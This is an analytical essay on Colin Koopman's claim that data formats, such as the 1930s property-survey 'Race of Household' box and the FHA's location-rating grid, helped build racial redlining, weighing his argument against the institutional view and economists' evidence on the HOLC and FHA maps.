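# Colin Koopman on data formats and racial redlining

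## Redlining and the view that institutions caused it

In *The Political Theory of Data* (2022), the philosopher Colin Koopman argues that racial discrimination can be present in the forms and categories people use to make data, before any official makes a decision or anyone runs a calculation. His main case is redlining in the United States, the denial or restriction of mortgage credit in a neighbourhood because of who lives there, especially their race. Most political theorists who write about redlining blame the federal government of the 1930s. Koopman agrees that it was to blame but thinks this explanation is incomplete.

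Koopman, a professor at the University of Oregon, works in both genealogy and pragmatism. Genealogy, which he takes largely from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, is the historical study of how practices that now seem natural came about. Pragmatism is the American school of William James and John Dewey. His first two books, from 2009 and 2013, dealt with the methods of both. *How We Became Our Data* (2019) applies genealogy to paperwork in three historical studies. His university profile lists them as identification papers such as birth certificates (about 1913 to 1933), personality psychology and its tests (1917 to 1937), and the entry of race into real estate appraisal (1923 to 1934). A reviewer for the Anthropology Book Forum found the real estate study by far the most detailed. Koopman's article, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, builds on that chapter and addresses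 its argument to political theorists. *Data Equals* (2025) extends his thinking to equality in data systems generally.

### Mortgages, appraisals and two federal agencies

A mortgage lender takes the house as security. If the borrower stops paying, the lender sells the house and hopes to recover at least what it lent, so before lending it wants an outside estimate of what the house would sell for, called an appraisal. Howell and Korver-Glenn (2022), in *Appraised*, describe how an appraiser today visits the house, notes its floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, then searches the records for similar houses that sold recently nearby. Lenders in the 1930s had the same reason to want an appraisal, and a poor one could mean a smaller loan or none.

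They also offered harsher terms, at least at the start of the decade. The journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates, in *The Case for Reparations* (2014), writes that a typical mortgage then required a large down payment and full repayment within about ten years. Two agencies of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of reforms during the Great Depression, changed this. In 1933 Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a temporary agency that refinanced the mortgages of owners struggling because of the Depression. The permanent Federal Housing Administration (FHA) followed in 1934. It insured private lenders against default, which made them willing to lend for longer and at lower interest. According to Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law* (2017), FHA-insured loans covered 80 percent of the purchase price and ran for twenty years. Coates, who describes the two agencies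 together, puts the down payment at 10 percent or less and the term at twenty to thirty years.

The FHA required its own appraisal before it would insure a loan. Lenders had always used appraisals to value houses, but the FHA also used them to decide whether the government would insure a family's mortgage, and its appraisers assessed the neighbourhood as well as the house. Gordon, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, traces the FHA's guidelines to a faulty theory that neighbourhoods pass "naturally" from all-white with high prices to all-Black with low ones. An agency that believed this would consider every Black family that moved in a financial risk.

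Both agencies drew maps of urban neighbourhoods. The HOLC's maps graded areas from A to D, with D in red, and its mapmakers generally gave the red grade to mainly Black districts. These maps have come to symbolise redlining, partly because they survive and the FHA's do not. Judging by the lending records, however, the FHA did more to exclude Black borrowers. Economists digitised more than 16,000 loans from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro for the study behind the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). The HOLC lent to Black borrowers roughly in proportion to their share of homeowners, and it had made 90 percent of its loans before its mapping project began in 1935. The FHA largely excluded Black borrowers and the inner city from the start. In Baltimore, the economists found only 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans between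 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds with HOLC loans. A large share of the 25 lived in Morgan Park, an upscale Black neighbourhood whose deeds barred white occupants.

### Formats and algorithms

Koopman uses "format" to mean the specification that fixes what can be recorded as data. For example, many websites ask new users to choose their gender from a list, often with two options and sometimes with more. Somebody chose those options, and somebody decided whether users may leave the field blank. Such choices make up the format. A user whose gender is missing from the list cannot enter it, and must enter something else if the field is compulsory. The term covers far more than file types such as PDF, since paper forms, registers and card indexes also have formats.

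Koopman uses "algorithm" to mean a step-by-step procedure that calculates a result from data already recorded. On a website, a routine that counts female users is an algorithm, and so is one that picks advertisements by gender. Many writers use the word loosely for an entire data system. Koopman restricts it to the processing so that he can examine separately how the data is recorded.

He supports the distinction with information theory. Claude Shannon, who founded that field in 1948, measured information by the amount of choice. If all *n* options on a list are equally likely, an answer carries log₂ *n* bits of information. That is one bit for a list of two, about 1.6 for a list of three, and just under five for a list of thirty. The person who writes the list therefore limits how much anyone can learn from the answers. Even a better algorithm can't recover from those answers a distinction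 that the list didn't allow. In the redlining case, the printed survey form corresponds to the drop-down list, and the appraiser's arithmetic corresponds to the algorithm.

### The case against the state

Philosophers usually discuss redlining in terms of agencies, statutes and official policy, and use none of this vocabulary. Those who disagree about the remedy still agree that institutions caused redlining.

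In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), Elizabeth Anderson argues for racial integration on the ground that segregation is a principal cause of inequality between groups. It cuts a disadvantaged group off from the networks through which people find jobs, makes it harder for members of the group to build wealth and get credit, and feeds the stereotypes behind further discrimination. She argues that it also damages democracy, since officials can neglect a segregated district without answering to it. In her account of redlining, the government is the main actor. In a passage Koopman quotes, she writes that "the state's role in constructing segregation has been large", and she points to the FHA's refusal of mortgage guarantees in Black and integrated neighbourhoods. The government's role matters to her argument because a sceptic could defend segregation as free association if Black and white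 families had simply sorted themselves by preference, but that defence is much harder to make when public money was involved.

Jonathan Kaplan and Andrew Valls, in *Housing Discrimination as a Basis for Black Reparations* (2007), start from the same history and argue for compensation. According to an Oregon State University summary of their paper, Black Americans earned about 60 percent as much as white Americans on average but owned only about 15 percent as much wealth. Income alone does not readily explain a gap that large. Home ownership explains much of it, because a house is by far the biggest asset of most middle-class families, and parents can draw on it to help their children buy. Kaplan and Valls argue that federal programmes made it easier for white families to acquire houses and deliberately made it harder for Black families. They call the government's role in lending "by far the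 most important factor" in creating segregated housing, and they estimate the debt in the billions of dollars, perhaps the hundreds of billions. They also urge basing reparations on housing discrimination rather than slavery, because the discrimination is recent, government agencies practised it, and many of the people it harmed were still alive when they wrote.

Coates found one of them, Clyde Ross, a Black army veteran who tried to get a mortgage in Chicago and heard from a loan officer that no financing was available. In 1961 Ross bought a house "on contract" instead. The seller kept the deed until the last payment, and could take back the house and keep the money if Ross missed a single one. Ross agreed to pay $27,500 for the house, which the seller had bought six months earlier for $12,000. By one estimate, 85 percent of Black home buyers in Chicago bought on contract during this period.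 Ross was 91 and still living in the house when Coates interviewed him.

From such cases Coates concludes that the federal government "engineered the wealth gap" through housing policy. He also responds to those who would rather blame private prejudice. When a Black family moved into Levittown, Pennsylvania, a white neighbour complained that every time he saw the husband, his own house lost $2,000 in value. Coates thinks the neighbour had good reason to be afraid, because federal redlining had made investment impossible wherever Black people lived, so prices did fall when they arrived.

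Coates credits the HOLC with pioneering redlining, but the Chicago Fed's loan figures are strong evidence against that. They are also the best evidence for the institutional view. The same Congress created the HOLC and the FHA within about a year, in the same segregated country, yet the two agencies lent in very different ways. The Chicago Fed brief attributes the difference to their mandates. The HOLC had to rescue existing borrowers, some of whom were Black. The FHA had to insure only "economically sound" loans, which it took as an instruction to avoid inner-city neighbourhoods and any whose racial make-up might change. If prejudice in the population at large were the whole explanation, the two agencies ought to have behaved more alike. The contrast is sharp, though the figures cover only three cities.

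Blaming the state is also attractive, as Koopman notes, because it leads to a clear moral verdict. The state acts in the name of all its citizens, so its wrongs implicate all of them, if only indirectly. Coates makes the same point when he writes that "the crime indicts the American people themselves". A government also outlives its officials, so it can still owe a debt after everyone who drew up the policy is dead, and it can raise taxes to pay. If many prejudiced neighbours were to blame instead, nobody in particular would owe that debt. Rothstein argues in *Powerful government policy segregated us; the same can desegregate us* that the nation has a legal duty to undo the racial boundaries with policies as deliberate as the ones that produced them, because boundaries created by government policy violate the Constitution.

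### Koopman's complaint

Koopman calls the focus on institutions crucial but objects to making it the only one. He says theorists who adopt it treat data technology as political only indirectly, as a tool the state happened to use. On this view, the forms and valuation formulas merely carry out a policy made elsewhere, so a theorist can ignore them and study the officials and statutes instead.

Koopman uses the familiar distinction between attitudinal and structural racism. Attitudinal racism lies in what individuals think and feel, as when a loan officer turns down Black applicants because he dislikes them. Structural racism is racial inequality that rules, institutions or technologies produce, whatever the intentions of the people who operate them. Suppose a second loan officer has no ill will but works for a bank that lends only where the FHA will insure. He turns down the same applicants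 as the first, and a kinder replacement would help only the first officer's applicants. Similarly, an appraiser today who prices a house by recent sales nearby can pass on the effects of old discrimination without sharing the old attitudes. The History News Network's *How "Sales Comps" Built Racism Into the Housing Market* begins with two Black scholars in Baltimore who sued over an appraisal that they say undervalued their home by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it blames the industry as a whole as well as individual appraisers.

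Koopman reasons that if racism is always at least partly structural, anyone who wants to understand it must examine the structures, and that information technology became one of the main ones in the twentieth century. This is fair, but it weakens his opponents' position less than it may seem to, because an FHA rule that constrains a fair-minded loan officer is already a structure. Anderson also looks well beyond the government when she turns from redlining to segregation in general. She discusses Black buyers who can afford a house in a white neighbourhood but stay away because of hostile neighbours, most of whose behaviour is legal. So the dispute is about which structures matter, and whether structures made up of paperwork and arithmetic deserve study in their own right.

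One of Koopman's reasons for thinking so is weak. He suggests that it "could not have been purely accidental" that data-driven redlining took hold just as the lynch mob was becoming an embarrassment, and he describes a long migration of racism from the plantation whip to the database. The timing is suggestive, but Coates's history of Chicago shows administrative exclusion and street violence going on side by side. The FHA had been at work for more than a decade when, in 1946, a crowd of thousands stoned the house of a Black doctor who had moved into Park Manor. In 1951 thousands of white residents attacked a building in Cicero that housed a single Black family.

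His better reason is that the government took over a method private business had already worked out. The Anthropology Book Forum's review of his book recounts that real estate professionals were treating a neighbourhood's racial composition as a factor in valuation during the 1920s, and the FHA did not exist until 1934. A defender of the institutional view can answer that the method became ruinous only once federal insurance stood behind it, and the size of the FHA's programme makes that a serious answer. But it doesn't explain the method itself. A loan officer could turn away Clyde Ross by looking at him, but to rate whole neighbourhoods by race, somebody first had to decide what would count as a household's race and then go from door to door recording it.

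## How race entered the appraisal formula and the survey form

In his textbook *The Appraisal of Real Estate* (1924), the appraiser Frederick Babcock wrote that "residential values are affected by racial and religious factors". Koopman reads him as proposing that appraisers could calculate the effect. Just over ten years later, Babcock was chief underwriter at the FHA, where underwriters decided which loans were safe enough to insure. The agency's head economist, Homer Hoyt, held similar views. Markley's *City Survey Program* reproduces a 1933 list in which Hoyt ranked racial and ethnic groups by their supposed effect on home values in Chicago.

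### The Rating of Location

The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1938) sets out the procedure that these men helped bring into government. For an ordinary owner-occupied house, FHA staff filled in four grids, which rated the property, the location, the borrower and, finally, the mortgage as a whole. A "valuator", the FHA's word for its appraiser, completed the location grid. It listed eight features, whose maximum points added up to 100. For each feature, the valuator put an X in one of six columns, headed Reject and 1 to 5. Column 5 earned the full points and column 1 a fifth of them. A total below 50 made the mortgage ineligible, and so did a single X under Reject.

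"Protection from Adverse Influences" was worth 20 points, more than any other feature except the economic stability of the residents, which was worth up to 40. Adverse influences included shops, factories, flimsy houses and some groups of people. The FHA told valuators to investigate the surrounding area for "incompatible racial and social groups" and to predict the chance of the location "being invaded by such groups". It reasoned that a neighbourhood would stay stable only if the same social and racial classes kept living there. Anything that kept other people out therefore counted as protection, including zoning, deed restrictions, a ravine, a park or a fast road. The American Social History Project's *A Government Guide to Redlining* shows that the FHA thought undeveloped land needed this protection most. Such land had few residents to assess, so a valuator had to rely on the deeds and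 on who lived nearby.

The Federal Housing Administration's *1936 Underwriting Manual* (1936) mentions "racial occupancy" in a passage on deed restrictions, where the 1938 edition has only "occupancy". The change could have made little difference, because the instruction about incompatible racial groups comes three paragraphs later in the 1938 edition.

Race could also lower the score under other headings. Valuators were to consider whether local schools had "an incompatible racial element", and whether families would find neighbours of similar "racial characteristics". On the borrower's grid, a buyer could lose points for moving to an area whose residents' class or race might weaken his interest in keeping the house. Valuators normally rated a location against others in the same price range, but the FHA told them not to if "certain racial aspects" put the locations in separate markets.

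The length of these passages is a poor measure of their influence, because one X could end an application and the loan records show how few Black borrowers were approved. Some sceptics think historians have made too much of the passages. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the Chicago Fed's brief, cites one who found that race takes up only a page and a quarter of a manual of more than 500 pages.

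Koopman describes the valuator's form as a simple algorithm for calculating home values. This isn't quite right, because the FHA made two separate calculations. Valuation estimated the price a buyer would be justified in paying, while risk rating estimated how likely the loan was to fail. The passage Koopman quotes about incompatible groups belongs to the risk rating. A family could therefore lose its mortgage insurance because of the neighbours' race even if the estimated price of the house stayed the same.

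The word "algorithm" also makes the process sound more mechanical than it was. The valuator chose where to put the X on the grid, with no rule for converting the number of Black households into a column, and the arithmetic started after that. "It is not a formula which can be applied without discrimination," the FHA warned its staff, using "discrimination" in its older sense of good judgement. Experienced mortgage men had also used their judgement to set the weights, which the FHA expected to correct as it learned more.

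Jennifer Light's *Discriminating Appraisals* (2011), a history of the FHA's map-based risk rating, suggests that officials nonetheless believed they were developing an objective aid to decisions. One of the system's stated aims was for different valuators to reach the same answer, and if that is what "objective" means, the officials had a point, though valuators who shared a prejudice would also have agreed. The results were not always uniform, either. Light had earlier found that the FHA allowed terms of no more than ten years in areas it graded C. Fishback and colleagues looked for such a limit in their loan records, and in the poorly graded parts of Baltimore they found many loans of twelve years or less beside loans of fifteen to twenty-five.

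### Locating the politics in the algorithm

Many scholars of data politics would start with this grid and its arithmetic. The political theorist Davide Panagia argues that algorithms have power because they predict what people will do and coordinate action around the prediction, without needing to forbid anything. People adjust to the prediction, and their behaviour becomes less varied. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), about search engines, and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) examine how such systems reproduce racial discrimination. Koopman borrows Benjamin's phrase "default discrimination" to describe how redlining made it possible to exclude people through routine office work.

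This approach adds to the study of agencies and statutes by showing at which step race counted and how many points it could subtract. It also explains how the method could move from private firms into a federal agency, since a written procedure works much the same in both.

In 1969, in one of the first critical surveys of redlining, the sociologist Rose Helper described a further effect, which she called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a valuator predicts that a neighbourhood will decline because Black families are moving in, the FHA refuses to insure mortgages there, fewer people can afford to buy, and prices fall. The next valuator then takes the lower prices as proof that the prediction was sound.

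Some direct evidence supports the middle of this chain. In January 1937 a Baltimore lender wrote in the FHA's own magazine that an insured mortgage on a block "gives us a gauge" for judging loans on other properties, and that several other institutions used the same gauge. An FHA decision about one house could affect what private lenders did on the rest of the street.

However, the prophecy was partly true from the start. Fishback and colleagues accept evidence that racial change was already lowering property values before the FHA existed, as white owners tried to keep Black families out. They think the agency probably made the effect worse. Savings and loan associations, which tended to avoid the FHA system, limited the damage by continuing to lend in places it excluded, adjusting the down payment and loan length to the risk.

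### Form B and the dependent argument

To predict an "invasion", a valuator had to know who lived nearby. Koopman looks for the origin of this knowledge in *Technique for a Real Property Survey*, a handbook that the FHA produced in 1935 with the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed people on public projects. The handbook explains how enumerators should survey a city's housing. They filled in a Form B for each dwelling, recording up to 29 items of information. One was Box N, "Race of Household", which offered the answers White, Negro and Other.

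Enumerators were to choose only one race for each household. If any member other than a servant was not white, enumerators were to "consider the whole household as belonging to that race". Koopman compares this to the one-drop rule, the American convention that a single Black ancestor made a person Black. The instruction gave no way to choose between Negro and Other for a household with members of both.

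Because the form made an exception for servants, it did not record the race of a live-in Black cook, even though she lived on the block just as her employers did. Its designers presumably thought that Black residents threatened a neighbourhood only when they lived there as householders or family.

Koopman uses the survey to support what he calls the dependent argument for studying formats. If algorithms are political, and algorithms depend on formats, then the politics of an algorithm already involves the politics of its formats. He takes the second premise from computer science, citing Niklaus Wirth's 1976 textbook *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. A data structure is the way a program organises its data. Wirth pointed out that the best method of sorting numbers depends on how the computer stores them. A method that suits a file on disk, which the computer reads in order, may be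 a poor choice for numbers in memory, which the computer can read in any order. Koopman treats data structures as formats, and concludes that scholars who study only algorithms have left out half of Wirth's equation.

Koopman also has to show that what makes the algorithm discriminatory depends on the format. Dependence alone would not make the format political, just as the FHA's use of pencils for its arithmetic did not make pencils political. Box N can meet this requirement, because a different rule for households would change a block's recorded race even if nobody moved.

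### One block and one rating

An imaginary block has twenty households. Eighteen contain only white people. In another, a white man lives with his Black wife, his white mother and his white brother. In the last, a white couple employ a live-in Black cook.

The enumerator marks the mixed household Negro, although three of its four members are white. He marks the couple's household White, because the cook is a servant. The block is therefore recorded as nineteen White households and one Negro household, or 5 percent Negro. With the same two Black residents, it would have had no Negro households if the handbook had gone by the majority in each household, and two, or 10 percent, if the handbook had counted servants.

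Fishback and colleagues quote Hoyt's opinion, published in 1939, that even one nonwhite person on an otherwise white block "may initiate a period of transition".

Suppose a valuator rates a house on the next block. The maximum points below are the FHA's from 1938, but the marks are invented. He puts most features in column 3. He would put protection in column 4, but he takes the one "Negro" household in the survey as a sign of change and marks column 1 instead. In the last version, he also lowers schools and appeal by one column each, as the FHA's guidance allowed.

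| Feature | Maximum | No adverse mark | Protection in column 1 | Schools and appeal also lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relative economic stability | 40 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Protection from adverse influences | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Freedom from special hazards | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Civic, social and commercial centres, including schools | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Transportation | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utilities and conveniences | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
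| Taxes and special assessments | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Appeal | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **64** | **52** | **49** |

The adverse mark removes twelve points, and the location still passes with 52. Two small deductions elsewhere then lower the total to 49, and the FHA refuses the mortgage. This case is favourable because only places with the strongest economies could earn 40 points for stability. If the local maximum were 30, the three totals would be 58, 46 and 43, and the adverse mark alone would be enough for refusal. The valuator could also skip the arithmetic by marking protection Reject, and the FHA told him he "must not hesitate" to do so where a location had little or no protection.

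A barely passing rating also counted against an application. In the final grid, the lowest of the three ratings for property, location and borrower counted for up to 27 points and the highest for only 16. A solid house and a reliable borrower could therefore only partly make up for a poor location.

The location grid has no box for race. Someone who later saw a "4" beside "Protection from Adverse Influences" could not tell whether the valuator had been worried about a factory or about the race of a family nearby.

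### Whether the survey reached the valuators

Koopman says valuators could consult a map or table based on someone else's survey of a neighbourhood's racial composition, so they did not necessarily survey it themselves. He documents the survey in his article but cites no source for the claim that valuators could rely on such a map or table.

The FHA instructed each local office to keep a file of population statistics, including race, for analysing neighbourhoods and rating locations. It listed real property inventories, the type of survey the 1935 handbook describes, among the sources for this file, and noted that its underwriting staff did few surveys of their own. The FHA also chose typical locations as benchmarks and filed each under a code that included race. The code 28W7-12-9, for example, meant neighbourhood 28, white, with houses priced from $7,000 to $12,000 and a typical house at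 $9,000. The other racial letters were M for mixed, F for foreign and N for Negro. Valuators rated nearby houses by comparison with these benchmarks. The clerk who first checked an application had maps that marked whole areas as ineligible.

But these codes don't match Box N, which has no answer for "foreign", so an office that used the letter F must have got the information elsewhere. The FHA also listed the census, city directories and "local informed persons" as sources.

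Fishback and colleagues provide the best evidence that surveys affected the ratings. Relief agencies had made block-by-block inventories of 152 cities by the end of 1935, and the FHA helped lead the revision of the survey method that year. In January 1935, it published a trial study of Peoria to find out whether such data would help in "the risk rating of neighborhoods". The study was about 200 pages long, with 20 maps and data on all 1,167 blocks, and the FHA concluded that such data were "of great value".

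This links block surveys to the FHA's ratings, but it links Box N to them less strongly. Peoria's inventory dates from 1934, before the handbook, and the economists do not list race among the things the FHA mapped there. The agency had also begun grading neighbourhoods by then. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) describes two surviving FHA maps of Racine and Kenosha, Wisconsin, dated 1934, which name Hoyt as the person who ranked the neighbourhoods.

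Few FHA rating maps survive, because the agency destroyed them after a lawsuit in 1969. On a surviving map of Greensboro, someone drew a red pencil line across the city, and nearly all the loans the FHA insured there lie on one side of it. Nothing on the map indicates why the line was drawn or what data the person used. Neither Koopman's article nor the economists' study traces a particular household from a survey form to a valuator's X.

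Baltimore is the hardest case for Koopman. It had no block-level data until 1940, yet the FHA was as restrictive there as in Peoria and Greensboro, which both had inventories. Fishback and colleagues suggest that FHA underwriters there relied on rents or some other substitute. The dependent argument still holds in its general form, since a valuator in Baltimore needed racial categories to decide which groups were "incompatible". But the FHA could evidently exclude Black neighbourhoods without Form B. In a city with a survey, the form made exclusion easier, because an official could look up the racial make-up of a block he had never visited.

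## Whether a data format can discriminate by itself

According to the dependent argument, a format is political only because an algorithm uses its data. Koopman also makes what he calls an independent argument, that a format is political before any agency or algorithm uses the data. He compares formats with guns and nuclear reactors, building on a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" A pistol is very good for killing and nearly useless for anything else, even though it doesn't kill anyone by itself. Similarly, a gender list with two options is good for sorting people into two genders and little else. Whoever adopts the list has already settled part of what will happen to the people who fill it in.

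His other main example is names. Some social media platforms require a legal name, and most expect it to have a fixed surname. This causes trouble for people who have two surnames in no fixed order, have no surname, or use different names in different settings. It also almost certainly takes up more of women's time than men's, because women more often change their names when they marry or divorce and then have to correct their records at dozens of offices. Koopman proposes adding up the hours but doesn't do so himself. Agencies also use the name to find a person's other records, so a problem with the name can affect all of them. Probably nobody who designed a name field wanted to give women extra paperwork. Koopman holds that formats can do unintended harm, even when the people involved were trying to avoid it.

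The comparison with guns suits some formats better than others. An appraiser can use the answers to a plain question about race to avoid Black neighbourhoods, and a historian can use the same answers to prove that he did. Much of the economic research on redlining depends on the race column of the US census. The comparison fits Form B's rule for households better than anything else in the paperwork of redlining, because that rule had narrower uses. It left out servants and gave a mixed household a single race, so nobody could have used it to count a city's Black residents accurately. It was much better suited to marking addresses where white buyers might object to the neighbours.

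### Infopower and fastening

Koopman calls the power exercised by formatting people as data "infopower", and its effect on them "fastening". A format fastens people both by tying them to set categories and by speeding up how others handle them. A census form allows only certain answers about race, and once the answers are in a database, officials can quickly produce many reports on a community. In a property survey, an enumerator could fix a household's race on paper in one visit, and a distant bank could then use the record to make decisions about people it had never met.

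State coercion ultimately relies on physical force, whereas someone who doesn't fit a format goes unread and can try again or go elsewhere. Foucault's "discipline" trains individual bodies and his "biopower" regulates populations of living beings, but Koopman describes infopower as taking hold of people through their data.

Koopman also thinks that the data reach the people they describe and change what those people believe they can do. In his article he offers no supporting testimony from anyone the enumerators surveyed, and many residents may never have known what the form recorded about them.

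Some readers think Koopman is making a much larger claim. In a symposium on his book at Syndicate, the philosopher Daniel Smith writes that the redlining chapter shows the entire structure of infopower to be "inevitably racist". Koopman replied that he had "nothing to disagree with" in Smith's summary. Daniele Lorenzini comes close to Smith's reading in his 2020 review of the book. He thinks the politics of data and of race "inevitably tend to merge", though he notices that Koopman sometimes seems to resist this conclusion.

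In a note to the 2022 article, Koopman writes that formatting in itself is neither good nor bad, and that particular formats can have good or bad effects. He also accepts that some categories are innocent, and he denies that fastening is inevitable or beyond challenge. None of this fits with Smith's sentence, and Koopman's reply reads more like thanks for a friendly summary than a considered endorsement of the word "inevitably". His evidence could support only the more modest claim, because a history of redlining cannot show what every format must do.

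### Prohibition, equality and the state

The political theorist Jennifer Forestal, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, doubts that infopower differs from state coercion as much as Koopman believes. In August 2020 the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before returning to campus. The website for ordering the test left out some states, including Rhode Island and New Jersey, so students from those states could not comply. Until 2016 the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share, would not let applicants continue until they chose "male" or "female". Forestal thinks such forms prohibit things much as a sovereign does, but less openly.

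Koopman answers that a sovereign ultimately relies on violence, while a format works by specifying the shape that data must take. He wants to keep the two concepts apart so that researchers can study how the two kinds of power combine. This is a reasonable defence of the concepts, but the Virginia case raises a harder problem for the argument that a format can discriminate by itself. The gap in the list determined which students had a problem, but it kept them off campus only because the university had made the test compulsory. So although presumably nobody meant to keep out students from Rhode Island, the case is a weaker example of a format doing harm by itself than it looks.

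Forestal also suggests that people accept formats because formats treat everyone alike. She draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who thought democratic citizens would put up with a great deal for the sake of equality. Every profile on a social media site has the same fields, so in her view no user can rise above the others. Koopman replies that uniform records can have the opposite effect. Because the survey coded every house by race, some neighbourhoods could be made to "rise above the rest".

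Koopman is right that the format mattered to redlining, since an appraiser can't compare two blocks by race with information on only one of them. But the uniform record only made the ranking possible, and it was the FHA that decided a Black household counted as a risk. An agency enforcing fair lending could use the same kind of record to find banks that turn Black applicants away.

Johannes Lenhard makes a related criticism in his review for the Anthropology Book Forum. He observes that the state funds, regulates and runs data collection throughout Koopman's histories, and he suggests that a further study could examine this role more directly. The first birth certificate bill he mentions is from Pennsylvania in 1905, but registration became universal only when Social Security gave people a strong reason to want a certificate. Psychological testing became standard after the government tried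 it on recruits in the First World War. Form B also fits the pattern, since two federal agencies produced the handbook. Private appraisers did use race first, but Lenhard's examples suggest that a format has little effect until somebody powerful attaches a consequence to the answers.

### Harm without intent

Redlining is an awkward example of unintended harm, because the FHA's manual named race openly, as the property business had before it. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, quote a 1923 book on land values that claims a single Black family could depress prices on a white street and calls segregation "the reasonable solution". In 1924, the National Association of Real Estate Boards adopted a code of ethics that forbade members to introduce into a neighborhood people of "any race or nationality" whose presence would lower property values there. The officials who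 wrote Box N, with its exception for servants, almost certainly knew why appraisers wanted the information.

Koopman could reply that the people who design a form are often not the people who use it. An enumerator could fill in Box N and a clerk could look up the result without any ill will. A lender who relied on an FHA rating might not know that race had lowered it. Redlining therefore shows that people can carry out racial discrimination without intending to, which is enough for structural racism. But it doesn't show that a form can discriminate when nobody at any stage wanted it to. Koopman's discussion of name fields is better evidence for that, although the burden he describes falls on women and people with unusual names, and he doesn't connect it to race.

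### What the HOLC maps changed

Most attempts to measure the effects of redlining use the HOLC's maps, which cover more than 200 cities. The HOLC described each neighbourhood on its own form, which asked about housing, incomes and the percentage of "Negro" residents, among other things. Local estate agents and lenders helped to complete the forms and choose each neighbourhood's grade.

The HOLC made most of its loans before the maps were ready, so the maps could affect mortgages only if other lenders or agencies learned their contents. Historians disagree about how much this happened. The HOLC tried to keep the maps inside the government, but its local advisers already knew much about them. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder note in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021) that 8 of the 14 people who reviewed the Cleveland map came from local lending or appraisal businesses.

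Faber (2020), in *We Built This*, compared whole cities and towns that the HOLC appraised with those it did not. He took the change in segregation after 1930 in the appraised places and subtracted the change in the others, which removes any constant difference between the two groups. A gap opened between 1930 and 1950 and was still there in 2010, when appraised places scored 12 points higher on the dissimilarity index (the percentage of either group that would have to move for Black and white residents to be evenly spread). They also scored 16 points higher on Black isolation (the Black share of the population in a typical Black resident's neighbourhood) and 8 points higher on a third index of segregation.

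The HOLC was supposed to appraise cities with at least 40,000 people, and larger cities may have had other reasons to become more segregated. Faber controlled for population and racial make-up, among other things, and found much the same result. But he also found that the share of a city given each grade was a poor predictor of later segregation. If the descriptions of particular neighbourhoods had caused most of the harm, the grades should have predicted it better. His figures are better evidence about the effects of a federal programme's arrival, and of the policies that followed it, than about the effects of any form.

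Aaronson and colleagues compared homes on either side of the lines on the HOLC's maps of 149 cities, usually within a few blocks. The two sides often differed before the HOLC drew the lines, so the economists also tracked other boundaries for comparison, weighted to match the earlier trends. In a second test, they used only the HOLC lines that were least likely given the neighbourhoods' characteristics. The mapmakers may have drawn some of these just to close a shape, and the two sides showed no earlier differences. The economists estimate that the maps account for 15 to 30 percent of the gaps between C and D neighbourhoods in Black population share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the gap in house values.

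They also found effects between B and C neighbourhoods, where the maps account for about half the gaps in home ownership and house values. Almost no Black people lived in either before the maps were drawn, so a low grade could evidently do harm even where the entry for Black residents was close to zero on both sides of the line.

Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, avoided comparing neighbours. They trained a model to predict HOLC grades from the 1930 census, and it correctly graded 91 percent of the small areas held back for testing. They used it to draw maps for cities of 30,000 to 40,000 people, which the HOLC had left out, and compared those cities with mapped cities of up to 60,000. For example, they could compare the D areas of Phoenix with the parts of Raleigh that would have received a D.

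By 1940, house values in D areas were about 8 percent lower than they would have been without the maps, and the Black share of residents was 1.3 percentage points higher. Values fell by about 12 percent in Black neighbourhoods, but the economists found no clear effect in immigrant ones. They could not detect any remaining effect on prices in the mid-1980s. When they compared whole cities, regardless of grade, they found no significant short-term effect. Aaronson and colleagues found a significant effect in a similar comparison of small cities over a longer period.

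Hynsjö and Perdoni interpret their results as the effect of a tool that sped up mortgage decisions, although they infer the speed and don't measure it. This effect is close to part of what Koopman means by fastening. Hynsjö and Perdoni also say they cannot measure the effect of the maps' racial bias, because they would need a set of cities where lenders ignored race.

### Whether the race entry made the difference

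Fishback and colleagues examined why Black neighbourhoods got the grades they did. They matched the HOLC's maps of nine large northern cities to the 1930 census. More than 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in areas that later received a D, but 92 percent of the homeowners in those areas were white. They then calculated how likely each small district was to receive a D, using rents, house prices, occupations and other non-racial data. Among the districts that received a D, those with more Black residents were generally worse off. If the HOLC had often marked districts down for being Black, many of the Black districts in D areas should have been better off than the white ones.

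They estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. They conclude that most Black neighbourhoods would almost certainly have received a D even if the mapmakers had not known who lived there. Race did sometimes decide the grade. Aaronson and colleagues quote the file on a D area in Tacoma, Washington, that "might be classed as a 'low yellow' area" except for its Black and "low class Foreign" residents. Even if the estimate is right, the maps may still have done harm, because an accurate record of disadvantage can make that disadvantage worse.

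This finding is evidence against the view that the race entry on the HOLC's form was the main cause of the discrimination, but it supports Koopman's claim about intent better than his own example does. Earlier discrimination had left Black families poorer and with few other places to live. A form that asked only about rents, prices and jobs would therefore still have put most Black neighbourhoods in the lowest grade, even if an official had filled it in fairly and without knowing anyone's race.

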